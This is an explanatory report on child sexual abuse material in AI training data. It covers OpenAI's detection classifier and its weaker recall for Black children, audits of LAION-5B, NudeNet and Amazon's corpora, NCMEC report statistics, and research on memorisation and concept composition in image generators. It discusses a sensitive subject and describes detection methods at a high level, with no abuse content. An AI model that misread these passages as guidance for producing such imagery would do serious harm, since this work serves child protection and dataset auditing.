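On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a CSAM classifier, free to organisations it approves. It accepts photographic and AI-generated images and gives a separate signal for whether suspected CSAM may be AI-generated. OpenAI described it as the first broadly available classifier with such a signal, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). NCMEC helped train and evaluate the classifier on material from past cases, under controlled access.

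OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find about the same number of abusive ones. It also reported that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first estimate, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1.9. The benefit is that reviewers spend less time on images wrongly flagged as abusive.

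Three companies also tried the classifier before release, and each measured something different. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as novel CSAM, a measure of precision. The moderation company SafetyKit reported that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, a measure of recall. The video company invideo AI reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that also depends on the company's rules.

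The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier may be more useful to auditors than these headline figures. A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model and where it performs badly. ROOST calls this one the first ever for a CSAM classifier. Its most troubling figures concern race. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main detection signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported.

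The gap looks even larger in the miss rates. The classifier missed about 39% of the images tagged as Black and between 10% and 16% of the others, so it missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. An audit that relied on this classifier would be more likely to leave those children's images in the corpus and would undercount them, and an overall recall figure would not reveal the disparity.

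The cause is still unclear. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that OpenAI depends on data from third parties and that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance. They expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police database, to perform differently. They also argue that other providers' classifiers probably have similar gaps, which outsiders cannot check because those providers publish no model cards. One of them, Camille François, works with ROOST, whose moderation software connects to the new classifier, so the article's praise for OpenAI's openness is not disinterested. They are nonetheless blunt about the gap and call on OpenAI to investigate it and show improvement.

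ROOST lists further limits that OpenAI disclosed. The classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. Precision on test images can also differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

### From uploaded images to a web corpus

That last limit matters most to anyone using the classifier on training data. People upload pictures to an online service for different reasons than they post them on web pages, and some upload CSAM to misuse the service. Illegal images may well be far more common among uploads than in a scraped corpus.

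Fal's result can illustrate how much a classifier's precision depends on the share of images that are illegal. If one image in a thousand at fal were illegal, a figure invented for this calculation, and the classifier kept the same recall and false-positive rate on a web corpus where the share is one in a million, its precision would fall from 72% to about 0.26%. Only about one flagged image in 390 would be illegal.

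The error rates would probably also change. A web corpus has its own mix of advertisements, catalogue photographs, family albums, medical pictures and adult pornography, and the false-positive rate depends on that mix. Recall depends on the illegal images, which may be older, smaller or more compressed on the web than the ones people upload. The separate signal for AI-generated images would matter little for LAION-5B, whose pictures mostly predate realistic image generators, but more for a corpus scraped today.

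Even if the 48% reduction carried over in full, nearly all flags would still be wrong because illegal images are so rare. In the example above, the number of flags would fall from 5 million to 2.6 million, and about one in 580 would be correct. The ranking is more likely to carry over than the percentages. If illegal pictures still tend to score higher than lawful ones, an auditor can send a hotline the highest-scoring candidates first and use a sample of its answers to measure precision on that corpus.

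An independent researcher may not get access to OpenAI's classifier. OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, which suits a company with a moderation team better than a university group studying a public dataset. Such a group would need a hotline or an approved company to run the classifier for it. Comparisons between tools may also improve. In its model card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests of CSAM detection systems, and Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn, who wrote the position paper with Kale, is leading a ROOST study of the accuracy of existing tools.

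## What have the audits found?

Three searches of image collections have produced detailed public figures. David Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B in late 2023, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) checked NudeNet in 2025, and Amazon scanned its own training data throughout 2025. All three found CSAM. Their counts range from about 680 to more than a million, but nearly all of the largest count was false alarms, and the smallest came from by far the most contaminated collection.

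### How the Stanford team searched LAION-5B

According to 404 Media, the search began with a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a LAION-5B entry whose caption appeared to describe child exploitation. Thiel told Hendrix that the team's informant had been unable to get anyone to act. In September 2023 the team ran a first sample of suspicious entries through PhotoDNA and got no matches. PhotoDNA finds only known material, so this was weak evidence that the dataset was clean.

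The team then picked out the entries most likely to be illegal, based on their captions and LAION's own safety tags. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service fetched each picture from its web address, so Stanford's computers never downloaded it. By default the service handled about five requests a second, so checking all 5.85 billion entries would have taken 37 years. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries, or about half a percent of the dataset.

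MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the intermediate numbers for one segment of LAION-5B's multilingual part:

1. PhotoDNA matched 27 entries.
2. The team sent their addresses to C3P to weed out false matches.
3. A nearest-neighbour search from each of the 27 produced 2,773 further candidates, of which 1,954 were still online.
4. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these. They were copies of 43 different pictures, and some pictures appeared up to eight times.

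Thiel explained that the second step mattered because an unrelated picture among the starting images, such as a photograph of a toaster, would have spoiled the third step. About one in 22 of the neighbours that PhotoDNA could check was a match, and the number of matches in the segment rose from 27 to 115. All 88 new matches were known images that PhotoDNA would have recognised in the first pass if the team had submitted them. The team had not done so because neither the images' captions nor LAION's tags had put them near the top of the list.

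Neighbour searches across the dataset produced hundreds of thousands of candidates. The team also looked for previously unidentified material by running Thorn's classifier, in a temporary cloud environment, on pictures that PhotoDNA had not recognised. It sent the URLs of the highest-scoring pictures to C3P. It also compared the exact hashes in LAION's metadata with a list from NCMEC. In total, the team found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them.

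### Why so many totals are in circulation

News reports and later papers give other numbers for the same audit, mostly because they count different things. The Stanford Internet Observatory announced "hundreds" of known images, which fits with 1,008 validated entries if many were duplicates, as they were in the multilingual segment. 404 Media reported both the total of 3,226 and "at least 2,000" suspected entries. Thiel also concluded that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset by late 2023 would possess "thousands of illegal images", an estimate that includes images the team did not find.

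*AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (David, 2023), published in The Verge on the day the report came out, gave a minimum of 1,679 illegal images. This figure lies between the validated and suspected totals, so it may be a count from an intermediate stage or an earlier draft. The repository record for Thiel's report lists six revisions in the week after publication and a seventh in April 2024, so early articles may not match the current text. Without a breakdown of the figure, this explanation is a guess, and 1,008 is the better figure for confirmed entries.

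C3P could confirm matches only "where possible", so the 2,218 suspected entries that nobody validated may still be illegal. The number of illegal entries among the 3,226 is therefore between 1,008 and 3,226, and a perceptual match to a known image makes the upper part of that range more likely than the lower.

### How much the Stanford search missed

Thiel called the report's count "inherently a significant undercount" because the industry's hash lists are incomplete, some pictures had gone offline, the team had no access to LAION's original downloads, and the classifiers for unsafe content were not very accurate.

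Dead links are the only cause of undercounting whose effect can be calculated. About 30% of the checked links were dead. If illegal images had disappeared at the same rate as the others, the original number would have been about 1.4 times (1/0.7) what remained in late 2023. Thiel estimated that accounting for dead links alone would raise the count by 30% to 50%. For all the causes together, Thiel's "gut feeling" was two to five times the number found.

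That guess gives about 2,000 to 5,000 when applied to the 1,008 validated entries, and 6,500 to 16,000 when applied to the 3,226 suspected ones. LAION later removed 2,236 links after a comparison with hotlines' lists. That number fits the lower range, but this comparison, too, could find only known images.

The team examined only half a percent of the dataset, but its count can't simply be multiplied by 200 to estimate the total, because the team deliberately looked where it expected to find the most CSAM. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the CSAM was among entries that LAION's classifier had rated more than 90% likely to be explicit. But the team had started with the entries rated highest, so it was bound to find much of its material there. How much CSAM is among the entries with low ratings remains largely unknown.

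The Register notes that some of the images appeared more than once, so 1,008 is a minimum for the number of illegal entries in the dataset but not for the number of different pictures. We can't estimate the number of different pictures from the ratio in the multilingual segment, which had 88 entries for 43 pictures. A neighbour search is especially good at finding copies, so that ratio probably overstates how common they were elsewhere.

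### NudeNet: a hotline that could look for itself

C3P had two advantages over the Stanford team. Its analysts may view CSAM, and NudeNet circulated as image files, so dead links were not a problem. C3P used image matching and manual review, and found nearly 680 images among more than 700,000.

That total covers more than confirmed CSAM. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection describes it as known or suspected child sexual abuse or exploitation material and other harmful and abusive images of minors. More than 120 images showed identified or known victims, including Canadian and American survivors. Nearly 70 were sexualised images of children who were, or appeared to be, prepubescent, and over 130 were similar images of older minors. Even if these groups do not overlap, they account for fewer than half of the 680. The 120 are the safest basis for a comparison with LAION-5B, because the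 victims were already known.

About one image in 5,800 was illegal on the narrower count, and about one in 1,000 on the wider one. Both figures are probably too low, because C3P looked only for material it had seen before. A collection of nude pictures from social media, image hosts and adult sites could well include images of victims unknown to any hotline, and the check would have missed those images.

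C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used its images or used a classifier trained on them. These are very different degrees of involvement. Researchers who only cited the dataset never held the files, and those who ran the classifier had a program trained on them. Researchers who downloaded the images probably possessed CSAM without knowing it.

C3P reviewed 50 of the works to separate these groups. Thirteen had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier or model. If the rest followed the same pattern, about 65 of the 250 works used the dataset and about 145 used the classifier or model. These figures are rough because C3P did not claim that its sample was representative. They also exclude companies and private users who downloaded the files but published nothing. C3P identified at least one group at Canadian institutions that had used the images.

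The dataset had been available for more than six years when C3P sent a removal notice to the website that distributed it. The website no longer offers the identified images, but the notice did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. C3P therefore recommended, among other things, that university ethics boards ask where a project's training data come from and require reasonable steps to keep abuse images out.

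### Amazon's million matches

Amazon's search differed from the other audits because the company was checking data that it was about to use. According to its transparency report for 2025, Amazon scanned "billions of pieces" of publicly available content, flagged 1,098,047 images and videos as possible CSAM, removed them before training and reported them to NCMEC. When staff later reviewed the flagged items, they confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, about one in 251, and Amazon withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports.

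This is a poor result for hash matching, which normally makes few mistakes, and the cause was the threshold. Amazon compared its data with a database of known abuse images and used "an over-inclusive threshold for scanning", according to a spokesperson quoted in *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, The Star's full reprint of a Bloomberg investigation.

Even so, the scan wrongly flagged at most about 0.055% of what it examined, taking "billions" to mean at least two billion. Confirmed abuse images were hundreds of times rarer than these false positives.

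The loose threshold did little harm to the training data, since Amazon lost at most about one lawful item in 1,800. Amazon's mistake was to use the same threshold to decide what to report. At ten seconds an item, checking every flagged item before reporting would have taken about 3,050 hours, or a year and a half of one person's working time, which is not much for a company of Amazon's size.

The 4,376 confirmed items are a minimum, because the scan looked only for known material. Amazon's own staff reviewed the items, and the company has not published an outside check of those they rejected. Unlike the other audits' counts, the original count of 1,098,047 greatly overstated the CSAM that the search had found.

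### Why investigators could do little with the reports

Most CyberTipline reports concern something a user has done, such as uploading a file, and can lead the police to an account and a location. An image in scraped training data has no such user, so its most useful detail is the web address, which lets NCMEC ask the host to remove the picture and may point to whoever posted it. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, hosts take an average of 2.6 days to remove material after such a notice.

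Amazon's reports did not include the images' web addresses. NCMEC told Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies these reports, that they contained neither the file nor its hash. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that the reports were "inactionable". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, NCMEC told the US Senate in March 2026 that the police could not act on any of the 1.1 million reports. Real abuse images that Amazon reported could therefore stay online.

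Amazon replied that when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, it told NCMEC the reports would lack the necessary detail because the scanned data came from third parties. In the same statement, given to Engadget for *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, it said it had kept the channel separate so that these reports would not dilute its others. According to NCMEC, an Amazon representative also said the company had designed its systems not to collect or retain information about the underlying content.

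The second explanation is more revealing because it describes a choice. In January 2026, Amazon said it did not have the data for an actionable report. By 22 April, Amazon (2026) wrote in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley that it had identified web addresses, where available, for the confirmed images and given them to NCMEC. So at least some of the information could be recovered months later. Keeping each image's source address during scanning would have made this much easier, and LAION's volunteers had done so in 2022.

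Other companies filed far fewer reports, but McNulty said that their AI-related reports included details that NCMEC could pass on to the police. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found possible CSAM in training data and reported it. Meta said that it scans its data but did not say whether it had found any. Anthropic said that it scans its data and has had nothing of this kind to report.

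Amazon staff now review matches from the public web before the company reports them, and the reports now include source addresses, file names and the files themselves, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, which summarises an August 2026 letter from NCMEC. Amazon says its new filters have cut the false-positive rate substantially. It has not said whether they miss more illegal images, so a lower count for 2026 would not necessarily mean cleaner data.

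### How old photographs became a surge in AI-generated abuse

For about six months, politicians and journalists mistook Amazon's reports for evidence of a surge in AI-generated images. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. A press release for a Senate bill later cited the article as evidence that such images were spreading at an alarming rate.

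In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn traced the error to a checkbox labelled "Generative AI" on the CyberTipline form. Companies ticked it for AI-generated images, but also for written requests to a chatbot, abuse images that users had uploaded to an AI tool, and photographs found in training data. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, or 78%, and none of Amazon's concerned an AI-generated image. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that Pfefferkorn and colleagues had warned about the ambiguous box before the Times article appeared.

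At first, people thought these 380,000 reports were of AI-generated images. After Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), they appeared to be of photographs of real victims. Amazon's review then showed that nearly all of its reports for the year did not involve CSAM. If the error rate was the same in both halves of the year, only about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports involved CSAM.

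Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM reports. NCMEC published a fuller breakdown two months later, in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), and it supports only part of that conclusion. Of 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, 1.1 million came from Amazon. The others fell into these groups:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
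| Users altering or otherwise processing a CSAM file with an AI tool, without a text prompt | more than 145,000 |
| An AI connection that NCMEC could not determine | more than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| CSAM that companies other than Amazon found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |
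| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | about 3,000 |

These groups add up to at least 330,000 reports, compared with about 36,000 in 2024 after subtracting all 30,759 reports that Amazon AI Services filed that year. Reports of AI misuse therefore rose about ninefold even without Amazon, although better detection and new reporting habits may explain some of the rise. Pfefferkorn was right about the narrower claim, since only about 7,000 reports clearly involved someone making or holding AI-generated CSAM.

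Many AI-generated images also went unmarked on the form. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while companies had marked just over 11,000. A total based on the companies' labels was therefore badly wrong in both directions. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was modernising the form over several years, but that a better form would help only if companies filled it in.

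### Comparing the rates

The collections differ too much in size for raw counts to be a good comparison, so the table divides each count by the size of the collection. For Amazon, it divides by the smallest number that "billions" can mean.

| Search and what it counted | Count | Items in the collection | Per million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B, validated | 1,008 | 5.85 billion | 0.17 |
| LAION-5B, suspected | 3,226 | 5.85 billion | 0.55 |
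| NudeNet, identified or known victims | more than 120 | more than 700,000 | about 170 |
| NudeNet, all known or suspected | nearly 680 | more than 700,000 | about 970 |
| Amazon, confirmed after review | 4,376 | at least 2 billion | at most 2.2 |
| Amazon, flagged | 1,098,047 | at least 2 billion | at most 550 |

NudeNet stands apart from the other two on any reasonable reading, because no plausible correction for missed images closes its thousandfold gap with LAION-5B.

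The difference between Amazon and LAION-5B is less informative. Amazon's confirmed rate would be higher unless it scanned more than 25 billion items, but its search was also more thorough, so we should expect it to find more even in equally contaminated data. Amazon had the files and checked everything it meant to use, whereas the Stanford team examined about half a percent of LAION-5B and could not reach pictures that had gone offline. The two results suggest that a general web scrape contains roughly one known abuse image per million pictures, though the rate could be several times higher or lower. If so, a developer who downloads a billion pictures without checking them should expect hundreds of such images, or more.

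All these rates leave out novel material almost completely. The Stanford team made a limited search for it with Thorn's classifier, and the other two searches did not look for it. The share of a dataset that matches known material also rises even when the dataset stays the same, because hotlines keep adding to their lists. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with companies. Checking a 2022 copy of LAION-5B's pictures against today's lists would almost certainly produce more matches than were found in 2023.

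### What has appeared since

No outside body appears to have published a comparable audit since C3P's. Fortune (2023) noted that the Stanford team had scanned only LAION-5B, so other public datasets might contain abuse images too. Thiel told Hendrix at the time that some newer collections were larger and might be harder to search, and that he hoped to examine them.

Companies now appear to search more than before. A data scientist at Thorn told Bloomberg that many more developers had asked for help with cleaning datasets over the previous year, including "some of the biggest players". This may explain the 12,000 training-data reports from companies other than Amazon, almost three times Amazon's confirmed total. NCMEC has not published how many of those reports were correct or how much data the companies had scanned, so outsiders cannot calculate how common illegal images were in that data.

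Outsiders have mostly had to rely on what companies disclose about their private training corpora. In a lawsuit described in Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that xAI trained its chatbot Grok on CSAM and that the model recreated victims' abuse. The allegations do not include a count of images in xAI's training data. If the case goes far enough for a court to order disclosure, it could produce the first outside examination of a large developer's private corpus.

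## Does contamination explain what a model can produce?

Abuse images in a training corpus could let a model reproduce the likenesses of particular victims, and could also give it a general ability to depict child sexual abuse that it would otherwise lack. Image generators do sometimes copy training images, mostly ones that appear many times in the corpus. The general ability probably comes more from combining concepts the model learned separately, so a model could have it even if its corpus contained no CSAM. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the abuse images add, and the law prohibits training models with and without them to compare the results.

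### Copies of training pictures

A model has memorised a picture if someone can get it to generate a near-copy. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, turned this into a measurement. They treated a training picture a and a generated picture b as two lists of d numbers between 0 and 1 and computed the distance

ℓ(a, b) = √( Σ (a_i − b_i)² / d )

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" counted a training picture as extracted from Stable Diffusion if a generated picture was within a distance of 0.15 from it, where 0 means the two are identical. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

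The researchers generated 500 pictures for each of the 350,000 most duplicated entries in the training data. Different random noise should produce different pictures, so if the same picture kept coming back, the model had probably memorised it. The researchers extracted 94 training pictures, or 109 counting near-copies that they recognised by eye. Even among the most duplicated entries, 109 is only about one in 3,200. But 58% of the extracted pictures were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject.

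Most of the extracted pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates among 160 million training pictures. The team had searched for duplicated pictures, so this figure may overstate how many copies memorisation requires. In a separate test, the team tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and recovered none. Google's Imagen, however, reproduced three of the 500 most unusual pictures in its training data, and all three had appeared there only once. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity and its longer training on a smaller dataset.

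In the segment of LAION-5B for which detailed figures exist, known abuse images appeared up to eight times, far below 100. On this evidence, Stable Diffusion is unlikely to closely reproduce most of the abuse images it was trained on. The risk is greater for any victim whose photographs have many more copies elsewhere in the corpus. Thiel warned in the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, that repeated copies reinforce the images of specific victims. Abuse photographs might also be unusual enough for a model to reproduce, like the three images that Imagen reproduced.

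Newer models copy their training images less. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes near-exact copying as much rarer in models whose developers removed duplicates before training. It therefore studies only "template" memorisation in Stable Diffusion 2.0, in which the model repeats the layout of a training image but varies some of the details. A victim might still recognise such a partial copy.

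Most of this research concerns old models. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) relied on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, with 446 known pairs of captions and pictures for version 1.4. Researchers need the training data to show that a model has copied a picture, and few developers of newer generators publish theirs. Outsiders therefore know little about how often today's leading models memorise pictures.

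### A recognisable person without a copied picture

A model can also produce a new picture of a real person. Nasr and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion could generate an entirely recognisable picture of Barack Obama that was not close to any training picture. Under their definition, this is not memorisation, but a new image showing an abuse victim's face could be just as harmful to the victim.

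Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training pictures a model needs before it can imitate someone. They counted the training pictures of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians and generated 1,000 new pictures of each person. They then sorted the people by that count and looked for the point at which the generated faces began to resemble the real ones. For early versions of Stable Diffusion, this happened at 234 pictures for politicians and 364 for celebrities. For version 2.1, the figures were 369 and 527.

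Even the lowest of these numbers is nearly a quarter of the 1,008 validated entries in LAION-5B, so few victims, if any, are likely to have passed the threshold through the confirmed images alone. The captions also named the public figures, which links a face to a word, but the caption of an abuse image may not identify the child.

These are only rough guides. One actor seemed to be an exception because the model produced a good likeness of her from only 172 pictures, until Verma and colleagues found another 12,177 under a different spelling of her name. A victim's images could be hard to count for similar reasons, and the total would include any ordinary photographs of the same person.

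The thresholds apply to a model's original training. An offender who fine-tunes a model on photographs of one child needs far fewer images. If a hotline finds AI-generated images of a known victim, fine-tuning is therefore a more likely explanation than contamination of the original training data.

### Combining what appeared separately

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) split the American definition of CSAM into two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model that has learned both from lawful pictures may be able to combine them. The researchers conclude that removing only CSAM from a corpus is probably not enough to stop a model from generating it.

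Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied concept composition with simple shapes. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small, which gives eight combinations. They trained small diffusion models on some combinations and tested them on the rest. Three classifiers judged the shape, colour and size of each result, and the score was the product of their probabilities:

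accuracy = p(shape) × p(colour) × p(size)

If a model must get three independent parts of a combination right, a probability of 0.5 for each gives an accuracy of 12.5%, and a probability of 0.9 gives 73%. The ability to produce a new combination can therefore seem to appear suddenly even though the model has been improving steadily at each part. New combinations that differed from the training pictures in one property also came earlier than those that differed in two.

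Okawa and colleagues warn against applying these results directly to large models, which combine some concepts more easily than others. Stable Diffusion 2.1, for instance, could produce lizards in unfamiliar colours, but when prompted for pandas in new colours, it tended to change the background or lighting instead.

Kale and colleagues ran a similar experiment on photographs of faces. They trained models on 4,000 pictures of blond people without glasses and between 64 and 4,000 pictures of people with glasses who were not blond. No training picture showed a blond person with glasses, but the models could generate one when trained on enough pictures of people with glasses. The researchers then repeated the experiment with black hair, using a generation method designed to elicit the combination.

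| Combination | How the pictures were generated | Training pictures with glasses | Outputs showing the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair and glasses | Without steering towards the combination | 750 | about 0.1% |
| Blond hair and glasses | Without steering towards the combination | 1,000 | 1.5% |
| Black hair and glasses | Steered towards the combination | 64 | 9% |
| Black hair and glasses | Steered towards the combination | 250 | 27% |

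In the first experiment, adding a third more pictures with glasses made the combination about fifteen times as common. The second suggests that a model may be able to produce a combination that it rarely produces by default, though some of the gap between the experiments could come from the change of hair colour. The thresholds are a poor guide to commercial generators, because these were small models trained on a few thousand faces. Kale and colleagues do not establish how the threshold changes with size.

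LAION-5B had plenty of material for concept composition. It contained about 175 million lawful explicit entries and, on the highest estimate derived from Thiel's figures, about 16,000 abuse images, a ratio of more than 10,000 to one. It also contained ordinary pictures of children. Thiel told Hendrix that the first Stable Diffusion models had been trained on all three kinds of picture, and blamed the combination for their ability to produce CSAM.

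This argument is weakest in its choice of proxy. Glasses are a small object on a face, and a model that can add them may not combine concepts involving whole bodies as well. Creţu and colleagues, who used children wearing glasses as their own proxy, accept that CSAM is more complex and that a model's abilities may differ between the two. They could not test this because generating CSAM is illegal where they work.

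### What the abuse images may add

Concept composition may let a model generate CSAM without training on abuse images, but such images could still make it better at doing so. They show the combination directly, whereas Okawa and colleagues found that models needed considerably more training to produce new combinations of rare concepts. The images could also matter despite being a tiny share of the corpus. A few hundred pictures were enough for Stable Diffusion to imitate one person's face, and LAION-5B contained at least 1,008 abuse images.

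Thiel cautions in the Stanford report that the amount of CSAM in the dataset does not necessarily mean that it drastically influences a model's output beyond what the model can do by combining the concepts of children and sexual activity. He adds that it "likely does still exert influence". The report's abstract describes an attempt to measure the part that CSAM played in training, but the methods it lists can only establish how much CSAM was present, not what a model learned from it.

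A more recent study could be read as evidence of that influence. *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models* (Göller and Steinebach, 2026) tested six prominent image generators with requests that explicitly specified adults. All six produced images of people whom age-estimation software classified as underage. *AI image generators unintentionally produce images of minors* (2026), a summary from ATHENE, the German research centre behind the study, reports that the test covered 400,000 erotic images and that the problematic share was as high as 36%.

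This is strong evidence that a user can get such images without asking for them, which matters in Germany, where even unintentional possession can be a crime. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because the study did not compare models trained with and without CSAM. A model could produce these images because of contamination, because it combines youthful features with adult content, or because many of the adults in its lawful training pictures look very young. Age-estimation software also makes mistakes, particularly with people close to 18, so some of the people it classified as underage may look like adults to a human viewer.

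### What a controlled comparison would need

To measure the effect of contamination, researchers would have to train two models that differed only in their exposure to CSAM. One corpus would contain the abuse images, and the other would have the same number of lawful pictures in their place. The researchers would repeat the training several times from different random starting weights, because two models can differ by chance even if their data are the same. They would then give all the models the same requests and have assessors count the illegal outputs without knowing which model had produced them. For the general ability, the effect would be

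effect = P(illegal output | CSAM in the corpus) − P(illegal output | no CSAM in the corpus)

To find out whether the models reproduced particular victims, the researchers would also have to compare the outputs with the original photographs.

A second pair of corpora, both without lawful sexual images of adults, would help to separate the effect of contamination from that of concept composition. If the abuse images made a large difference only in this second pair, models trained on the first pair probably already had the ability through concept composition.

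This would be expensive even with legal images. Verma and colleagues estimated that training a series of models to find the imitation threshold for a single concept could cost $10 million.

With CSAM, the experiment would also be a crime for almost anyone who tried it, because it would involve holding abuse images, training a generator on them and producing new ones. Suppose the contaminated model gave an illegal result 2% of the time and the clean one 1%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,300 outputs from each model, including about 70 illegal images across both. The experiment would also reuse victims' photographs without their consent and leave behind a model that someone had to keep secure.

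The police are the only group Kale and colleagues describe that is allowed to both hold abuse images and generate new ones. Britain's planned authorised testers could measure what a finished model produces, but they couldn't tell how much of it was due to contamination without an otherwise identical model trained without the illegal images.

Comparing existing models is a poor substitute, because models with different training data usually differ in other ways too. For example, Stable Diffusion 2.1 needed more pictures than its predecessors to imitate a person, and Verma and colleagues suspect this was because it used a different text encoder, the part of the model that processes the user's words.

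Researchers could lawfully run part of the experiment with a proxy concept. Kale and colleagues excluded all pictures of blond people with glasses from the training data. Researchers could add 10, 100 and then 1,000 such pictures and measure how much more often the model produced the combination. This would show how much a few direct examples add to what the model can already produce by combining concepts, at least for hair and glasses.

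### Why removal matters to victims

Removing abuse images can be right even if it leaves a model's abilities unchanged. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, treat the presence of these images in training data as a form of revictimisation in itself. This is a moral argument and doesn't depend on what the model later generates. Each developer who downloads an abuse photograph makes another copy of it and uses it to build a product. That copy is illegal even if it barely changes the model's weights.

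Reporting the image can also get it taken offline, and removing it from the corpus eliminates the risk that a model trained on the cleaned version will memorise it. That risk may be small for any one picture, but the harm would fall on someone who has already been abused. Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that the harms of AI-generated images of known victims include psychological distress that continues even after the victims have left the abusive environment.

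These benefits also affect how thorough a clean-up should be. A developer who only wanted to limit what a model can do might reasonably ignore the last few images after removing the rest, but the clean-up would then have achieved nothing for the people in those images. Kale and colleagues recommend that developers ask survivors for their views on partial cleaning.

Removing CSAM from a corpus helps the children shown in it much more than it helps a child who has never appeared in an abuse image but whose school photograph someone alters with an image generator. Protecting the child in the photograph means limiting which concepts a model can combine, so some researchers have tried retraining models without images of children.

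## Does cleaning the data and retraining solve the problem?

A developer who learns that a training corpus contains CSAM can delete the images and train a new model on what is left. The new model learns nothing from the deleted images, but it still learns from any the search missed, and it may still be able to produce CSAM through concept composition. Researchers have therefore also tested removing every picture of a child, or every sexual picture, before training.

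### How LAION cleaned LAION-5B

LAION heard about the Stanford findings from Bloomberg, one day before Stanford published them. It withdrew LAION-5B and the datasets derived from it on 19 December 2023. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION told users that European data protection law required them to delete such material immediately. It later complained that the Stanford team had known about the problem for weeks or months and should have warned LAION before telling the press.

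LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. To make it, LAION compared the exact hashes it had stored for its entries with lists from two hotlines and from Thiel's team at Stanford. It also checked the entries' web addresses against hashed addresses from the IWF.

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matching entries |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
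| Thiel's team | 3,114 | 1,714 |

Some entries matched more than one list, so LAION removed 2,236 links in total. These included all 1,008 links that outside bodies had validated for the Stanford audit. LAION also removed links from a list of 399 that Human Rights Watch had sent because the pictures, though not CSAM, might reveal private information about children.

LAION then made two versions. For the "research" version, it also dropped every entry that both scored very high on its classifier for sexual content and had a caption containing a suspicious keyword recommended by child-protection organisations. This removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the original. For the "research-safe" version, LAION lowered the threshold to exclude most lawful sexual pictures as well, which brought the total removed to about 176 million, or 3%.

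LAION chose the first threshold because nearly all the matches had very high scores. But according to its log, Thiel supplied hashes for 92 suspected images with scores below that threshold. LAION could use the hashes to look for those 92 images, but a similar image not on anyone's list would pass the filter.

Developers can also use the new list to clean an old copy by deleting every picture whose entry no longer appears. This works only if they kept a record of which stored file belongs to which entry. Comparing the old and new lists doesn't show which entries LAION suspected, because tens of millions of harmless ones are also missing from the new list.

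### What "known links" leaves out

LAION's scientific lead, Jenia Jitsev, called Re-LAION-5B the first dataset of its kind to be thoroughly cleaned of links to suspected CSAM known to LAION's partners, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. The partners' lists used for the cleaning could not include novel material or anything the partners verified after July 2024.

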